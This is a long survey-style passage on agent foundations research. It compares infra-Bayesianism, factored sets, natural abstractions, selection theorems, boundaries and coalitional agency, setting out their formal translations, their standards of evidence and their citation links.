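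The two theories also differ on when an agent can ignore what might have happened. The coin example that motivated the infra-Bayesian update rule has two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS. What the agent says after heads affects neither the coin nor the reward after tails, so by Garrabrant's definition of observation the agent can safely assume heads. But an infra-Bayesian agent that forgot about tails would lose its reason to follow its plan, because the reward after tails differs between the two environments and helps determine which is worse. With a single distribution, the reward after tails would be a constant, and the agent could forget it without harm.

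The two approaches also conflict over where variables come from. Wentworth and Lorell assume that two agents agree on how to divide their observations into parts, while Garrabrant considers every possible variable and tries to infer which are basic. The factors in a factored set can't serve as the parts over which natural latents are defined, because factors are independent and have nothing in common except a constant. The parts have to be variables that depend on some of the same factors. For example, if two rooms both have their heaters off, the weather is a natural latent over the rooms and belongs to the history of each.

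This suggests a simple translation that follows from the definitions. If each part determines a latent in every possible world, the latent depends only on factors that every part depends on, so its history is a subset of each part's history. An exact natural latent therefore comes before (in Garrabrant's sense) the parts that share it, or at the same time. The argument fails for approximate latents, which may depend slightly on a factor that affects none of the parts.

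Garrabrant similarly suggested that *Y* is a good abstraction of *X* if, given *Y*, the details of *X* are independent of everything the agent cares about. This resembles Wentworth's requirement that a latent should mediate, except that it depends on the agent's interests. Garrabrant called the idea "very vague and rough".

### Proved translations

The closest links are between Garrabrant's own theories. Garrabrant and colleagues show that Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians had already studied. A factored set model with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame, except that it doesn't record which factor is the agent. In the room example, the factors would be the controller's four policies and the two kinds of weather. A model with three factors can represent one team member's choices, the rest of the team's choices, and the environment.

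Causal graphs can be turned into factored space models, but the reverse isn't always possible. This is because of the rules that each kind of independence obeys. Under the composition rule, if *X* is independent of *Y* and *Z* separately, it is independent of the pair. Statistical independence can break this rule. Suppose the weather *W* and the heater *H* are independent fair coins, and *R* records whether they match. Then *W* is independent of *H* and of *R*, but *H* and *R* together determine *W*. Independence in causal graphs and factored spaces obeys the rule because it is based on what a variable depends on instead of the information it gives about other variables.

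Causal graphs and factored spaces differ on the intersection rule, which states that if *X* is independent of *Y* given *Z*, and of *Z* given *Y*, then *X* is independent of the two together. The rule fails for a list of measurements and their average. Causal graphs, unlike factored spaces, satisfy it anyway, so they misrepresent such cases. In their 2024 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that independence alone is enough to define time order. *X* comes before *Y* exactly when every variable that is structurally independent of *Y* is also structurally independent of *X*. A definition of boundaries might be able to use this order instead of the clock time that Garrabrant objected to.

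The conversion theorems of March 2026 link natural latents and condensation. Most of the proved translations of infra-Bayesianism connect it to work outside agent foundations. For example, Kosoy and Pathak show that their setting includes the stochastic linear bandit, a standard problem in which the average reward depends linearly on the learner's choice. Each hypothesis allows every distribution with the right average, and the true distribution can apply in every round, so any learner that solves their robust problem also solves the standard one with the same regret.

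These results form three separate clusters. One connects Cartesian frames, factored sets and causal graphs, another connects natural latents and condensation, and the third connects infra-Bayesianism to mainstream learning theory. No comparable published theorem seems to connect the clusters to each other.

### Kosoy's agenda as a full theory

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which sets out five problems, is the most detailed plan for a complete theory of agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions Wentworth's selection theorems when discussing how agents arise, and Demski and Garrabrant's work when discussing AIXI's privileged position. It treats both as related work, not as parts of the theory.

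The agenda would also cover agents that learn about one another. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. If Alice uses it, Bob faces an opponent he never considered possible. This is the grain of truth problem. An earlier solution gave the agents access to a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. But there are many such oracles, and all the agents must use the same one, which Kosoy says amounts to designing the agents centrally. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a complete model of its opponent, because its hypotheses can leave some of the opponent's behaviour open.

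Until recently, the main regret bounds came without an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case where the reward is linear and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. A simple version of their learner keeps a region of outcomes it treats as possible. It picks the option with the best worst case in this region, tries it repeatedly, and enlarges the region if the average outcome falls outside. The full algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret over *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so they have no efficient exact solution unless P = NP.

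This is progress on one part of the agenda, but the efficient case has no states or irreversible mistakes. Outside Kosoy's group, Aryal and colleagues have used the theory to build an agent. The theory doesn't yet include the mathematics of concepts or boundaries.

### Active inference and category theory

Kulveit told Filan that proponents of active inference roughly claim to have a "super general theory of agency" for living systems. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents the theory against the background of reward maximisation, which underlies game theory, control theory and much of economics. It notes that researchers in reinforcement learning have always had to add incentives, such as rewards for curiosity.

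Active inference includes the standard model as a special case. Suppose the heater's controller assigns comfort a preferred probability of 0.9. A comfortable room carries a penalty of 0.15 bits and an uncomfortable one 3.32 bits, so minimising the average penalty is the same as maximising the chance of comfort. In general, if the logarithm of each preferred probability counts as a utility, and information has no value in itself, an active inference agent maximises expected utility. But the controller needs a probability for the weather. Without one, active inference doesn't give the infra-Bayesian answer, which is to toss a coin. Active inference has far more users, mainly in neuroscience, than any of the five programs, but the programs have borrowed little from it beyond the idea of a Markov blanket.

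Category theory would give the formalisms a common language, not a new theory of agents. Cartesian frames already form a category, as do the variables in Eisenstat's condensation, and the Topos Institute has explored a similar treatment of boundaries. Some categorical work on credal sets has no connection to infra-Bayesianism. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) uses graded monads, which track what the steps of a program do besides return a value. In one example, a robot's attempt to move forward succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Two attempts give four combinations of extreme values, which determine the credal set for the robot's final position. The chance that both attempts succeed is between 0.36 and 0.81.

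Researchers can use category theory to state exactly what a translation preserves, but they still have to decide what is worth preserving. For example, Cartesian frames and credal sets both have categorical descriptions, but those descriptions alone don't provide a useful map between them.

### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a "scale-free" theory that applies equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. He thinks expected utility theory describes conflict between agents well but separates beliefs from goals too sharply. Active inference unites beliefs and goals, but as far as he knows it can't model goals that compete within one agent. He therefore proposes to treat every agent as a coalition of smaller agents, which would use a prediction market to settle beliefs, auctions to choose actions, and votes to settle values. He hypothesises that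 utility maximisers bargaining over how to make joint decisions would often arrive at something like this.

Ngo's proposal draws on earlier work in the field. It takes its market from logical induction and its auctions from a framework that Demski helped develop. It also relies on a result by Critch in which agents with different beliefs bet their future influence on their disagreements.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove the first theorems in this direction. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which stands for both what it predicts and what it wants. A group combines its members' distributions by multiplying them:

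$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The weights β add up to 1, and *Z* scales the probabilities so that they also add up to 1. A member gains from joining if the expected value of log *P*ᵢ(*o*) is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

Two members who disagree can't both gain if there are only two outcomes. Suppose one gives comfort a probability of 90% and the other 60%. With equal weights, the group's probability is about 79%. Both members score higher when comfort is more likely, so the second gains from the rise from 60% and the first loses from the drop from 90%.

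With three outcomes, both can gain. Suppose two friends each give Italian food 90%, but one gives Thai 9% and Mexican 1%, and the other does the reverse. The group's distribution is about 94% Italian and 3% each for Thai and Mexican. Each friend's expected score rises from −0.52 to −0.46 bits, because multiplying reduces the probability of the options they disagree about. Averaging the two distributions instead would lower both scores to −0.64. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never help one member without hurting another.

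These results explain when a coalition would suit its members, but they don't show that bargaining leads to Ngo's markets, auctions and votes. The property also isn't automatically scale-free, since an agent may gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. Cartesian frames combine the options of a team's members but don't represent their preferences. Lee and colleagues' theory complements frames by combining those preferences, though it doesn't represent options.

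Some readers doubted that a new theory was necessary. One argued that two merging AI systems would want an arrangement that neither could improve on without hurting the other, and that such arrangements produce an ordinary utility maximiser, after a coin toss if necessary. Ngo replied to a similar objection that real bargainers would exaggerate their needs, and that whoever lost out would have reason to break the deal. Another critic pointed out that a working approximation of AIXI adapts to many tasks without any obvious subagents. For now, the theory's formal development depends mostly on Ngo and his co-authors.

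### High-actuation spaces

In work on high-actuation spaces, Sahil, a member of Demski's usual circle, questions whether one fixed formalism is the right goal. Much alignment research assumes that AI systems will keep running on a stable base, which is currently linear algebra on graphics chips. If future systems run on something very different, such as brain-like hardware, methods that read or adjust a network's internal activity may no longer apply. A theory of agents would then have to describe what stays the same when the base changes.

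That would be a broad kind of unification, but the program has not produced a theorem that translates between the existing formalisms. It has a small group of contributors besides Sahil, including Steve Petersen.

### Reinforcement learning has no standard agent either

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that reinforcement learning, a much larger field, also lacks a canonical model of an agent. The field has a canonical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, but it has no equivalent for agents. Q-learning, a popular algorithm, is one way to build an agent but doesn't explain what agents are in general. Abel and colleagues want researchers to develop a canonical model of agents, and they cite Richens and Everitt's theorem as an example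 of the work needed. They think reinforcement learning could then become a paradigm for the whole science of intelligent agents.

The lack of an agreed definition of an agent therefore doesn't make agent foundations unusually immature. The five programs' lack of a shared format for describing environments is a greater disadvantage. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, two researchers can test different algorithms on the same Markov decision process and compare the results. Even the weather outside one room had to be represented as a pair of columns, a credal set, an independent factor or part of a joint distribution, depending on which program's tool was used.

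## What each program counts as success

Researchers in agent foundations have no common tasks on which to compare their theories, so they have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. They all value mathematics, but they disagree about what they should check it against.

### The founders' standards

Kosoy trusts her outline of a theory because it is simple, meets requirements that seem natural and yields non-trivial theorems. By non-trivial theorems she mainly means the usual results of learning theory, such as what an agent can learn and how much regret it must incur. None of these three reasons is a prediction about an existing system. Petillo, who interviewed Kosoy about her agenda, explains the appeal of mathematical precision by saying that disagreements become "a clash of intuitions" when people argue informally about whether an AI has goals or understanding.

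Garrabrant looks for important concepts that don't fit together properly and asks what they are made of. He told Filan that this was how he got from Cartesian frames to factored sets. A Cartesian frame combines each of the agent's options with each state of the environment, which assumes that either could change while the other stayed the same. Garrabrant felt that a theory should derive this independence from something more basic, and trying to do so led him to orthogonality. The earlier theory seemed to him "not quite philosophically right", although he had found no counterexample to it.

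He also likes a definition to have two kinds of support. For Cartesian frames, he had one very short but opaque definition of a subagent, and others closer to what people mean by the word. Their agreement showed that the short definition captured something people care about, and its simplicity suggested that the concept was natural. The equivalence of Turing machines and the lambda calculus supported the definition of computability in a similar way.

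Altair calls deconfusion the "sole guiding principle" of his research. One check on it is whether he can deconfuse other people. If he can't eventually convince them, he may be wrong even though he no longer feels confused. Another check is a list of examples that any definition of optimization or agency has to handle. *My research agenda in agent foundations* includes evolution, humans, a gas at equilibrium, a ball rolling down a hill and a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle. If optimization means that a system's state moves into a small region of the possible states, the ball counts as an optimizer, because it always ends up at the bottom. Anyone who proposes this definition must accept that or explain what the definition is missing.

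Wentworth wants definitions that still work when someone is trying hard to exploit them. His example in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) is a device that must not leak its internal signals by radio. Engineers might ensure that the leaked signal is uncorrelated with the internal one, but an adversary could still learn from subtler patterns. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, yet the leak reveals whether the signal is 0, which is 0.92 bits of information. If the mutual information between the two signals is zero, no analysis of the leak can recover anything about the internal signal.

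Such a definition can be slightly wrong everywhere and still work. If a stand-in for someone's goal is always within ε of the real goal, the option that scores best on the stand-in is within 2ε of the best possible score on the real goal, because the stand-in's score can be at most ε too high for that option and at most ε too low for the best one. A definition that fails badly in some unusual situation is dangerous, because a strong optimizer will tend to find that situation.

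Wentworth's larger hope is a "grand theorem" that would join natural abstractions to selection theorems. It would show that certain structures inside a system under selection pressure tend to match the natural abstractions in its environment. Researchers could then train a network on some environment, find the structures described by the theorem, and translate them into a form people can read. He calls the imagined instrument for doing this a "pragmascope".

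### "The Plan" and how it has gone

Wentworth is unusual in publishing forecasts and later scoring them. Since 2021 he has ended each year with a post on "The Plan". The plan is to clear up confusions about agency and abstraction, use the results to read an AI's internal concepts, and then direct the AI towards a good target expressed in those concepts.

| What Wentworth expected | What he reported later |
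|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022 | 2022: this mostly hadn't happened |
| A paradigm for alignment within five years of 2021 | 2022: its general shape was tentatively visible. 2024: he had largely given up hope of one |
| About eight years of work from 2021, three on core concepts and five on putting them into practice | 2022: on schedule or slightly ahead. 2024: he would need to be three or four times as productive to feel on track |
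| A working image editor based on natural latents, begun in late 2023 | 2024: the project had been a major mistake |

Wentworth's optimism in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) came partly from other people's work. He thought that he, Garrabrant and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had all arrived at roughly the same problem of abstraction by early 2022, which he took as a typical sign that a paradigm was starting to form. Two years later he expected to do more of the work himself, with Lorell and a narrower group of contributors.

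In the same update, he wrote that theory had progressed faster than he expected and practice more slowly. He called this "a potential red flag" that the theory was losing contact with reality, though the gap was still too small to worry him much. An attempt to compute abstractions in Conway's Game of Life had failed, but a similar calculation on an image network had worked "quite well".

The image editor was supposed to narrow the gap by letting users change natural latents inside an image generator. If the latents matched human concepts, the edits would feel natural. After three or four months the editor didn't work well, but Wentworth was more troubled by how little the failure had taught him about the theory. When a reader asked about the earlier success, he explained that it had involved a small network for handwritten digits and that the results had been about equally good both times.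 He had called the 2022 results a success because he was content to move anything in a natural way, and the 2024 results a failure because he now wanted to do things like move one person's head.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes natural latents as a "foothold", and arguably the only rigorous one so far, but Wentworth now focuses mainly on finding the next one. He acknowledges that although the theory may identify which variables belong in a high-level description, such as the temperature and volume of a gas, it reveals little about the laws that relate them or the best way to represent them. It also gives no efficient way to fill in realistic low-level detail from a high-level summary.

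Wentworth's main source of feedback is ordinary physical systems, since a theory of abstraction ought to apply to them. For example, he wants to explain why so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines, and suspects that this reflects something general about abstraction. One reader answered that people only draw diagrams they can follow, and that nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C because it would need countless arrows. Another thought that Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and that someone should first study many particular concepts in detail. The first objection seems more serious because it suggests that his evidence may reflect human limitations.

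### Four kinds of evidence

A theory of agents could gain support from a theorem, a definition that settles hard cases, a prediction about real systems, or adoption by other researchers. The table compares the standards that each program's founders set. The entries for selection theorems and agent boundaries rely more on interpretation, because their founding texts include less about standards.

| Program | Theorem | Definition for hard cases | Prediction about real systems | Adoption |
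|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Wanted | Required | Wanted | Hoped for until 2024 |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Required | Required | Not a stated test | Not a stated test |
| Finite factored sets | Wanted | Required | Not a stated test | Wanted |
| Selection theorems | Required | Not a stated test | Wanted | Not a stated test |
| Agent boundaries | Not required so far | Required | Wanted | Not a stated test |

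The programs differ most clearly in whether they make testable predictions. A selection theorem is supposed to hold for systems that evolution or training produces, and Richens and colleagues tested theirs on trained agents. Critch offered a conjecture instead of a theorem, but he wanted boundaries that an observer could measure. Zarncke's program could be tested on whether it found the agents in a simulation, and it sometimes failed. Kosoy and Garrabrant set themselves no such test, partly because a normative theory can be right even if existing agents behave differently.

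Adoption matters to Garrabrant because he wants factored sets to be a basic tool that people can use without thinking much about the details. It matters to Altair because he expects the right framework to convince everyone who reads it. In their dialogue on paradigms, Elizabeth asked Altair whether reducing confusion is useful if it predicts nothing. He thought it mostly makes research faster, but he acknowledged the risk in relying on whether people are convinced, since they can feel deconfused even when their beliefs make no sense.

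If researchers share standards, they should recognise one another's successes. Logical induction is a hard case because Garrabrant and Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* together, agree that its theorems are correct but disagree about whether they are a foundation. Garrabrant helped to invent the method, and he thinks Demski takes it more seriously than anyone else and builds on it. Garrabrant himself has returned to more basic questions, because logical induction relies on a notion of time and he doesn't yet know what time is.

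Wentworth judges other people's work in a similar way. He thinks active inference starts from a good intuition about thermodynamics and agents, but that its mathematics doesn't capture the central idea. He was also unimpressed by MIRI's early attempts to formalise corrigibility, which began with a list of things a corrigible AI should do. To him the list looked like "a grab-bag of tricks", with no guarantee that the items described a single concept. He would have started from an intuitive argument that corrigibility is a natural concept and formalised that. Kosoy, by contrast, thinks better of a theory if it meets a set of natural requirements. The two standards can agree in practice, since a simple theory that meets many requirements probably describes one concept. But a researcher who follows Wentworth would want to know why those requirements belong together before giving a theory much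 credit for meeting them.

### The dispute over feedback

In *Agent foundations*, Altair argues that he can't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist yet, and that today's AI models don't display what he wants to understand. The critic who doubted the comparison with computability replies that humans and current models are both available to study, and sees no reason to trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous AI if it can't explain anything about either. The critic also considers it an empirical question how far any of these systems can be described as agents. Another critic compares the field to string theory, which deals with energies that no experiment can reach. A researcher in agent foundations rejects the comparison and says the aim is a theory of agency in general, with testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

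These critics worry that research could drift towards mathematical models that are consistent and elegant but irrelevant. Someone who has spent years on such a model will easily see confirmation everywhere, and when feedback is slow, it may be a long time before anyone notices that the model is irrelevant.

Kwa has a different complaint, which applies to much of this exchange: people discussing the field's future skip its technical problems. Knowing whether armchair research can work in general wouldn't tell us whether, for example, natural latents have the right redundancy condition.

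Defenders of slow research think that demands for quick results would distort the founding of a new field. When a reader of Altair's agenda asked what his feedback loops were, another replied that too much pressure for speed leads people to work on whatever is easiest to see instead of what matters. Einstein, for example, noticed something strange about light at 16 and took about ten years to turn it into a theory, guided largely by his own sense of what makes a good theory. A supporter of faster feedback agreed that the danger was real, but thought that researchers could deliberately train this kind of taste and had to try. Einstein's example shows that slow work can succeed, but it doesn't help anyone predict which slow work will.

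Wentworth takes a middle position. He compares alignment to building a mile-high tower in the year 1600, and argues that the fastest route would have been to test materials and learn how structures bear loads, not to put up ever taller buildings. He also doubts that evidence from today's networks will stay relevant, because what researchers learn from a model that predicts text may not apply to a much larger one that in effect simulates a society of people talking to each other. These arguments are about where to look for feedback. Altair looks for it in published papers and conversations with other researchers, while Wentworth also tests ideas on simulated physical systems whenever he has something that seems workable.

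AI systems that can prove hard theorems may change how strongly a theorem supports the theory behind it. In a 2026 forum discussion about using such systems for alignment, a member of Kulveit's group said the bottleneck comes earlier, in turning concepts into mathematics. Another participant said that for most scientific and philosophical problems, most of the effort goes into finding a precise mathematical statement. The person who had started the discussion replied that faster proofs would help with that stage too, because researchers could quickly check what a proposed definition implies. At the end of 2025, Wentworth had similarly said he expects human understanding to be the main limit even if AI does some of the research, since people will still have to tell real progress from "slop". If they are right, a non-trivial theorem will become weaker evidence for a theory, and the reasons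 for choosing its definitions will matter more.

### What would make them give up?

Kosoy judges her theory by comparing it with its rivals, so she would presumably change her mind if a rival were simpler or had better theorems. A single disappointing result would not be enough, and someone else would first have to develop such a rival.

Altair began his research in 2022. He expected to have something that could be written up as a paper by the end of the third year, and a substantial body of results, even if negative, by the end of the sixth. His team's 2024 attempt to formalise the agent structure problem roughly meets the first target, though it doesn't reach a precise conjecture. He drops any task as soon as he stops thinking it worthwhile, but he doesn't say that missing the six-year target would make him quit.

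Garrabrant will keep an idea that he knows is wrong in many ways, as long as it keeps leading to good ones. If correcting the idea makes it less fruitful, he undoes the correction. By this standard, a framework fails when it stops leading to new ideas. He was similarly tolerant of flaws in factored sets, admitting to Filan that he still pictured a causal graph when he thought about one of his own examples. He called this a bad sign, but not a strong one for such a new theory.

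Wentworth said in 2023 that he would change strategy substantially if he thought dangerous AI was only about 18 to 24 months away. He has also given up several parts of his program. A few years earlier, he had tried to locate an agent inside a physical system by searching for a simple probabilistic model in the equations for how *E. coli* steer towards food. The calculation was extremely unstable because the equations didn't determine which model was there. He concluded that the obvious definition of an embedded agent leaves out constraints that people's intuitions rely on. One of these may be that an agent's concepts must correspond to things in its environment. This small experiment exposed a fault in a definition, which is the kind of result Altair doubts.

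In 2023 Wentworth also stopped framing half of his plan in terms of selection theorems. He now prefers singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. One reader objected that its basic version describes a learner that considers every setting at once, whereas real training explores only a few neighbourhoods. Wentworth kept the natural abstraction hypothesis through all of these changes.

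No founder has abandoned a whole formalism. Garrabrant came closest when he moved from Cartesian frames to factored sets, but he kept much of the earlier theory. Critch's sequence on boundaries ended in 2022 without a conclusion about whether the idea had worked.

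## Who cites and builds on whom

A founder can keep a formalism going alone for years, but it becomes part of a shared paradigm only if other researchers use its results as premises or parts of their own work. Reference lists are the easiest place to look for this, but a citation may only mean that one researcher has heard of another, so the purpose of each citation matters too.

### A count of references

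The count below covers the reference lists of five papers. Two are about factored sets, the founding paper by Garrabrant (2021) and a later one by Garrabrant and colleagues (2024) on factored space models. Two are about infra-Bayesianism, one by Appel and Kosoy (2025) on regret bounds and one by Aryal and colleagues (2026) on the first working agent. The fifth is by Wentworth and Lorell (2025) on natural latents. Factored sets is the only program with a founding text in the count, because natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism began as forum posts, which have links instead of reference lists. The count includes selection theorems and agent boundaries only as work that the five papers could have cited.

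Each reference counts in at most one column. "MIRI's earlier papers" means *Embedded Agency* and the papers on logical induction. Kosoy's 2017 paper on forecasting with incomplete models counts towards infra-Bayesianism because it was a forerunner.

| Paper | All references | Its own program | MIRI's earlier papers | The other four programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant (2021) | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
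| Garrabrant and colleagues (2024) | 27 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wentworth and Lorell (2025) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Appel and Kosoy (2025) | 27 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Aryal and colleagues (2026) | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the 83 references is to another program. Some of the missing links were impossible because the work to cite didn't exist yet. In September 2021, Garrabrant could have cited natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism, but selection theorems were only just appearing and boundaries came later. Each of the other four papers could have cited all four of the other programs, so the papers contain one of 18 possible links.

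Even that link depends on counting the cited work, Richens and Everitt's theorem that robust agents learn causal models, as part of Wentworth's program. The theorem fits his definition of a selection theorem, but it came from Google DeepMind. If only work done within his program counts, there are no links.

The next table grades the four references to work outside a paper's own program. A mention names a work without analysing it, a comparison explains how two theories are related, and a use in a proof takes a result as a premise.

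| Citing paper | Cited work | Grade | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant (2021) | *Embedded Agency* | Mention | Introduces a set of possible applications |
| Garrabrant (2021) | Logical induction | Comparison | Explains why its probabilities are hard to combine with factored sets |
| Garrabrant and colleagues (2024) | Richens and Everitt's theorem | Mention | Gives a reason to study causality |
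| Appel and Kosoy (2025) | Logical induction | Mention | Credits one inspiration for an algorithm |

None of the five papers uses another program's theorem in a proof, but at least one borrows from mainstream learning theory. To prove their lower bound on regret, Appel and Kosoy have to show that a learner can't easily tell certain environments apart. They use a lemma that Dylan Foster and colleagues published in 2021. The lemma limits how far the learner's whole histories in two environments can diverge, given how much the environments differ in a typical round.

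The papers on Garrabrant's theories also draw on work from outside agent foundations. Garrabrant and colleagues took the mathematics of Cartesian frames from Chu spaces and compared their treatment of groups with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences. The related-work section on factored space models covers only causality and probability, including several earlier attempts to handle variables that determine one another.

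### How much does a missing citation show?

A zero in the last column is limited evidence of isolation, because the papers don't reliably cite even their own programs. Wentworth and Lorell cite none of the earlier posts on natural abstractions, although their theorem came out of years of those posts. Appel and Kosoy don't cite the 2020 posts that founded infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues cite those posts but not Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds from the year before.

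One explanation is that authors writing for academics leave out forum posts, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some of them do cite informal sources. Three of the ten references in Garrabrant's founding paper are to LessWrong posts. All five of Aryal and colleagues' references to their own program are to forum posts, and Wentworth and Lorell cite a company's blog post about merging language models.

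The intended reader probably matters more. Aryal and colleagues place infra-Bayesianism within agent foundations, which they describe as a search for precise models of embedded agency. Yet they cite neither *Embedded Agency* nor any work from the other four programs. They wrote for a workshop on reinforcement learning and compare their agent with robust reinforcement learning, older theories of imprecise probability, and research on learners that face predictors. A reviewer at that workshop would want to know how the agent differs from existing robust methods and would have little reason to ask about natural latents.

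Some omissions are harder to explain in this way. Garrabrant sketched his idea of a good abstraction in 2021 without citing anyone, although Wentworth had been publishing on almost the same question for two years. Garrabrant may have thought his idea was still too rough to compare with other work.

Researchers also talk in person and in forum comments, and any resulting influence might never appear in a reference list. In the acknowledgments, Garrabrant thanks Alex Appel, who had co-founded infra-Bayesianism the year before, and Andrew Critch, who would start the work on boundaries the year after. In one forum exchange about infra-Bayesianism, a researcher pointed out some "philosophical convergence" with their own recent work and received the reply "Thanks, I'll look at that!"

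People who follow the field can therefore see connections that don't appear in the count. For example, Arb's reviewers put natural latents and factored space models under one heading in *Natural abstractions*, although neither paper cites the other's program. The two programs may really be similar, but their researchers had not yet used the similarity in their work.

A sample of five papers is too small to estimate how often researchers in the field cite one another. The clearest finding is that no proof in these papers depends on a result from another program. Citation habits affect this finding least, because an author may leave out an influence but is unlikely to use someone else's theorem without naming it.

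### Building within a program

The programs do better when judged by whether later work extends earlier work on the same theory. Garrabrant's own sequence of formalisms is the longest example, and one can follow particular ideas through it.

One of these ideas is observation. In a Cartesian frame, a person can observe the rain if their options include every combination of a response to rain and a response to sun. Garrabrant's 2021 paper rebuilds this definition using factors. The person's choice must not affect the weather, and it must split into parts, one for each kind of weather. In any other weather, that part must make no difference to anything the person cares about. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the parts are "what to do if it rains" and "what to do if it's sunny". The new definition keeps the idea of conditional choice but doesn't need a table that separates agent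 from environment.

The definition of time has also lasted. In 2021 Garrabrant proved that facts about orthogonality are enough to determine which variables come before others. In 2024 Garrabrant and colleagues replaced partitions with random variables and proved the same result again. They also kept the earlier paper's main theorem, with a new proof.

Other people did much of this later work. Matthias Mayer, who found the new proof, had written a bachelor's thesis on causality with deterministic relationships at the University of Kaiserslautern in 2023. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) cites that thesis and the 2021 and 2024 papers. It also cites Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 paper on infinite products of probability measures, which suggests that it takes up the infinite case Garrabrant left open.

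Infra-Bayesianism has a comparable case. Aryal and 14 colleagues, who do not include Kosoy or Appel, built a computer program that stores a short list of a-measures. That list depends on a theorem from Appel's 2020 posts, a founding text of infra-Bayesianism, which shows that only the "minimal points" of an infradistribution can affect its worst-case values.

Outsiders have contributed to other theories too. Nayebi and Cifuentes both built on the 2025 theorem about general agents and world models, and two researchers on a Dovetail project found the flaw in a proof about natural latents. So people other than the founders can understand and work on these programs' theories, but those who learn one program usually stay within it.

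### Borrowing across programs

The clearest borrowing in the five papers is from logical induction, which is older than all five programs. Logical induction treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a market and sets them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. Appel and Kosoy also used a market, to forecast observations when each hypothesis is a set of distributions. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecast whenever it conflicts with the hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens.

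A bettor whose hypothesis is true would profit steadily if the forecasts kept contradicting that hypothesis. It would eventually own more than all the wealth in the market, which is impossible, so the forecasts can't stay wrong for long. Appel and Kosoy measure the error in each round on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total error relative to any true hypothesis is at most

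$$\ln\left(\frac{2N}{\delta}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of hypotheses. For 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the limit is about 12.2, however many rounds there are.

Appel and Kosoy had to add a pessimistic bettor, which ordinary forecasting doesn't need. This bettor profits whenever the market overestimates the reward, even if the forecast is consistent with a true hypothesis. For example, if the hypothesis is only that an action earns at least 0.7 on average, and the action actually earns 0.8, then a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but still too high.

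Grading this link as a mention understates it, since the market is central to the algorithm. Still, Appel and Kosoy prove their own theorems about it. They also name two other inspirations, Kosoy's 2017 paper and 2005 work by Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk and Akimichi Takemura, who studied forecasting outside agent foundations.

Demski's paper for ILIAD combines Garrabrant's frameworks with Critch's boundaries, which makes it better evidence of a common toolkit than any of the five papers in the count. But Demski mainly borrowed Garrabrant's and Critch's ways of representing agents and variables.

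The best candidate for a proof in one theory that uses another theory's theorem is in the March 2026 work on condensation and natural latents, which neither Eisenstat nor Wentworth wrote. The proof turns two exact natural latents over the same observables into perfect condensations and applies Eisenstat's agreement theorem. Each latent then has nothing above it in its own arrangement, so each determines the other.

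Wentworth and Lorell had already proved this directly, so the argument adds nothing new about natural latents. Other proofs in the same work also use Eisenstat's results to derive statements about natural latents. This counts as building across programs only if condensation is separate from natural abstractions. The two theories have different inventors, but Eisenstat's paper notes how similar their motivations are.

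Researchers sometimes take up another program's question without using its tools. In 2021, Garrabrant and colleagues used Cartesian frames to ask how well a group agent can act when its members' values differ from its own. In 2025, Lee, Kondor and Ngo studied a related question without using Cartesian frames.

Outside the count, Kosoy, Nayebi, and Richens and colleagues all refer to Wentworth's work on selection theorems or the good regulator theorem. This may be because selection theorems are a type of result rather than a formalism, so a researcher can adopt the idea without learning new mathematics.

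### Shared authors

Some people have contributed to more than one line of work.

| Researcher | One line of work | Another line of work |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat | Condensation | Factored space models |
| John Wentworth | Natural abstractions | Selection theorems |
| Andrew Critch | Logical induction | Agent boundaries |
| Scott Garrabrant | Logical induction | Cartesian frames and factored sets |
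| Paul Rapoport | Tiling agents | The first infra-Bayesian agent |

Eisenstat is the most important of these for the question of convergence. He helped Garrabrant work out the ideas behind factored space models and then published condensation, so part of the similarity between the theories may come from one person's way of thinking. That possibility makes the similarity weaker evidence that independent researchers are arriving at the same answer, though no less useful.

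Projects that share a researcher don't always cite each other. Rapoport co-wrote *Understanding Trust* with Demski and mentored the group that built the infra-Bayesian agent. Both projects deal with agents whose environment responds to their whole policy, not only to their actions. But the group's 2026 paper doesn't cite *Understanding Trust* or any other work on tiling.

### How quickly results get reused

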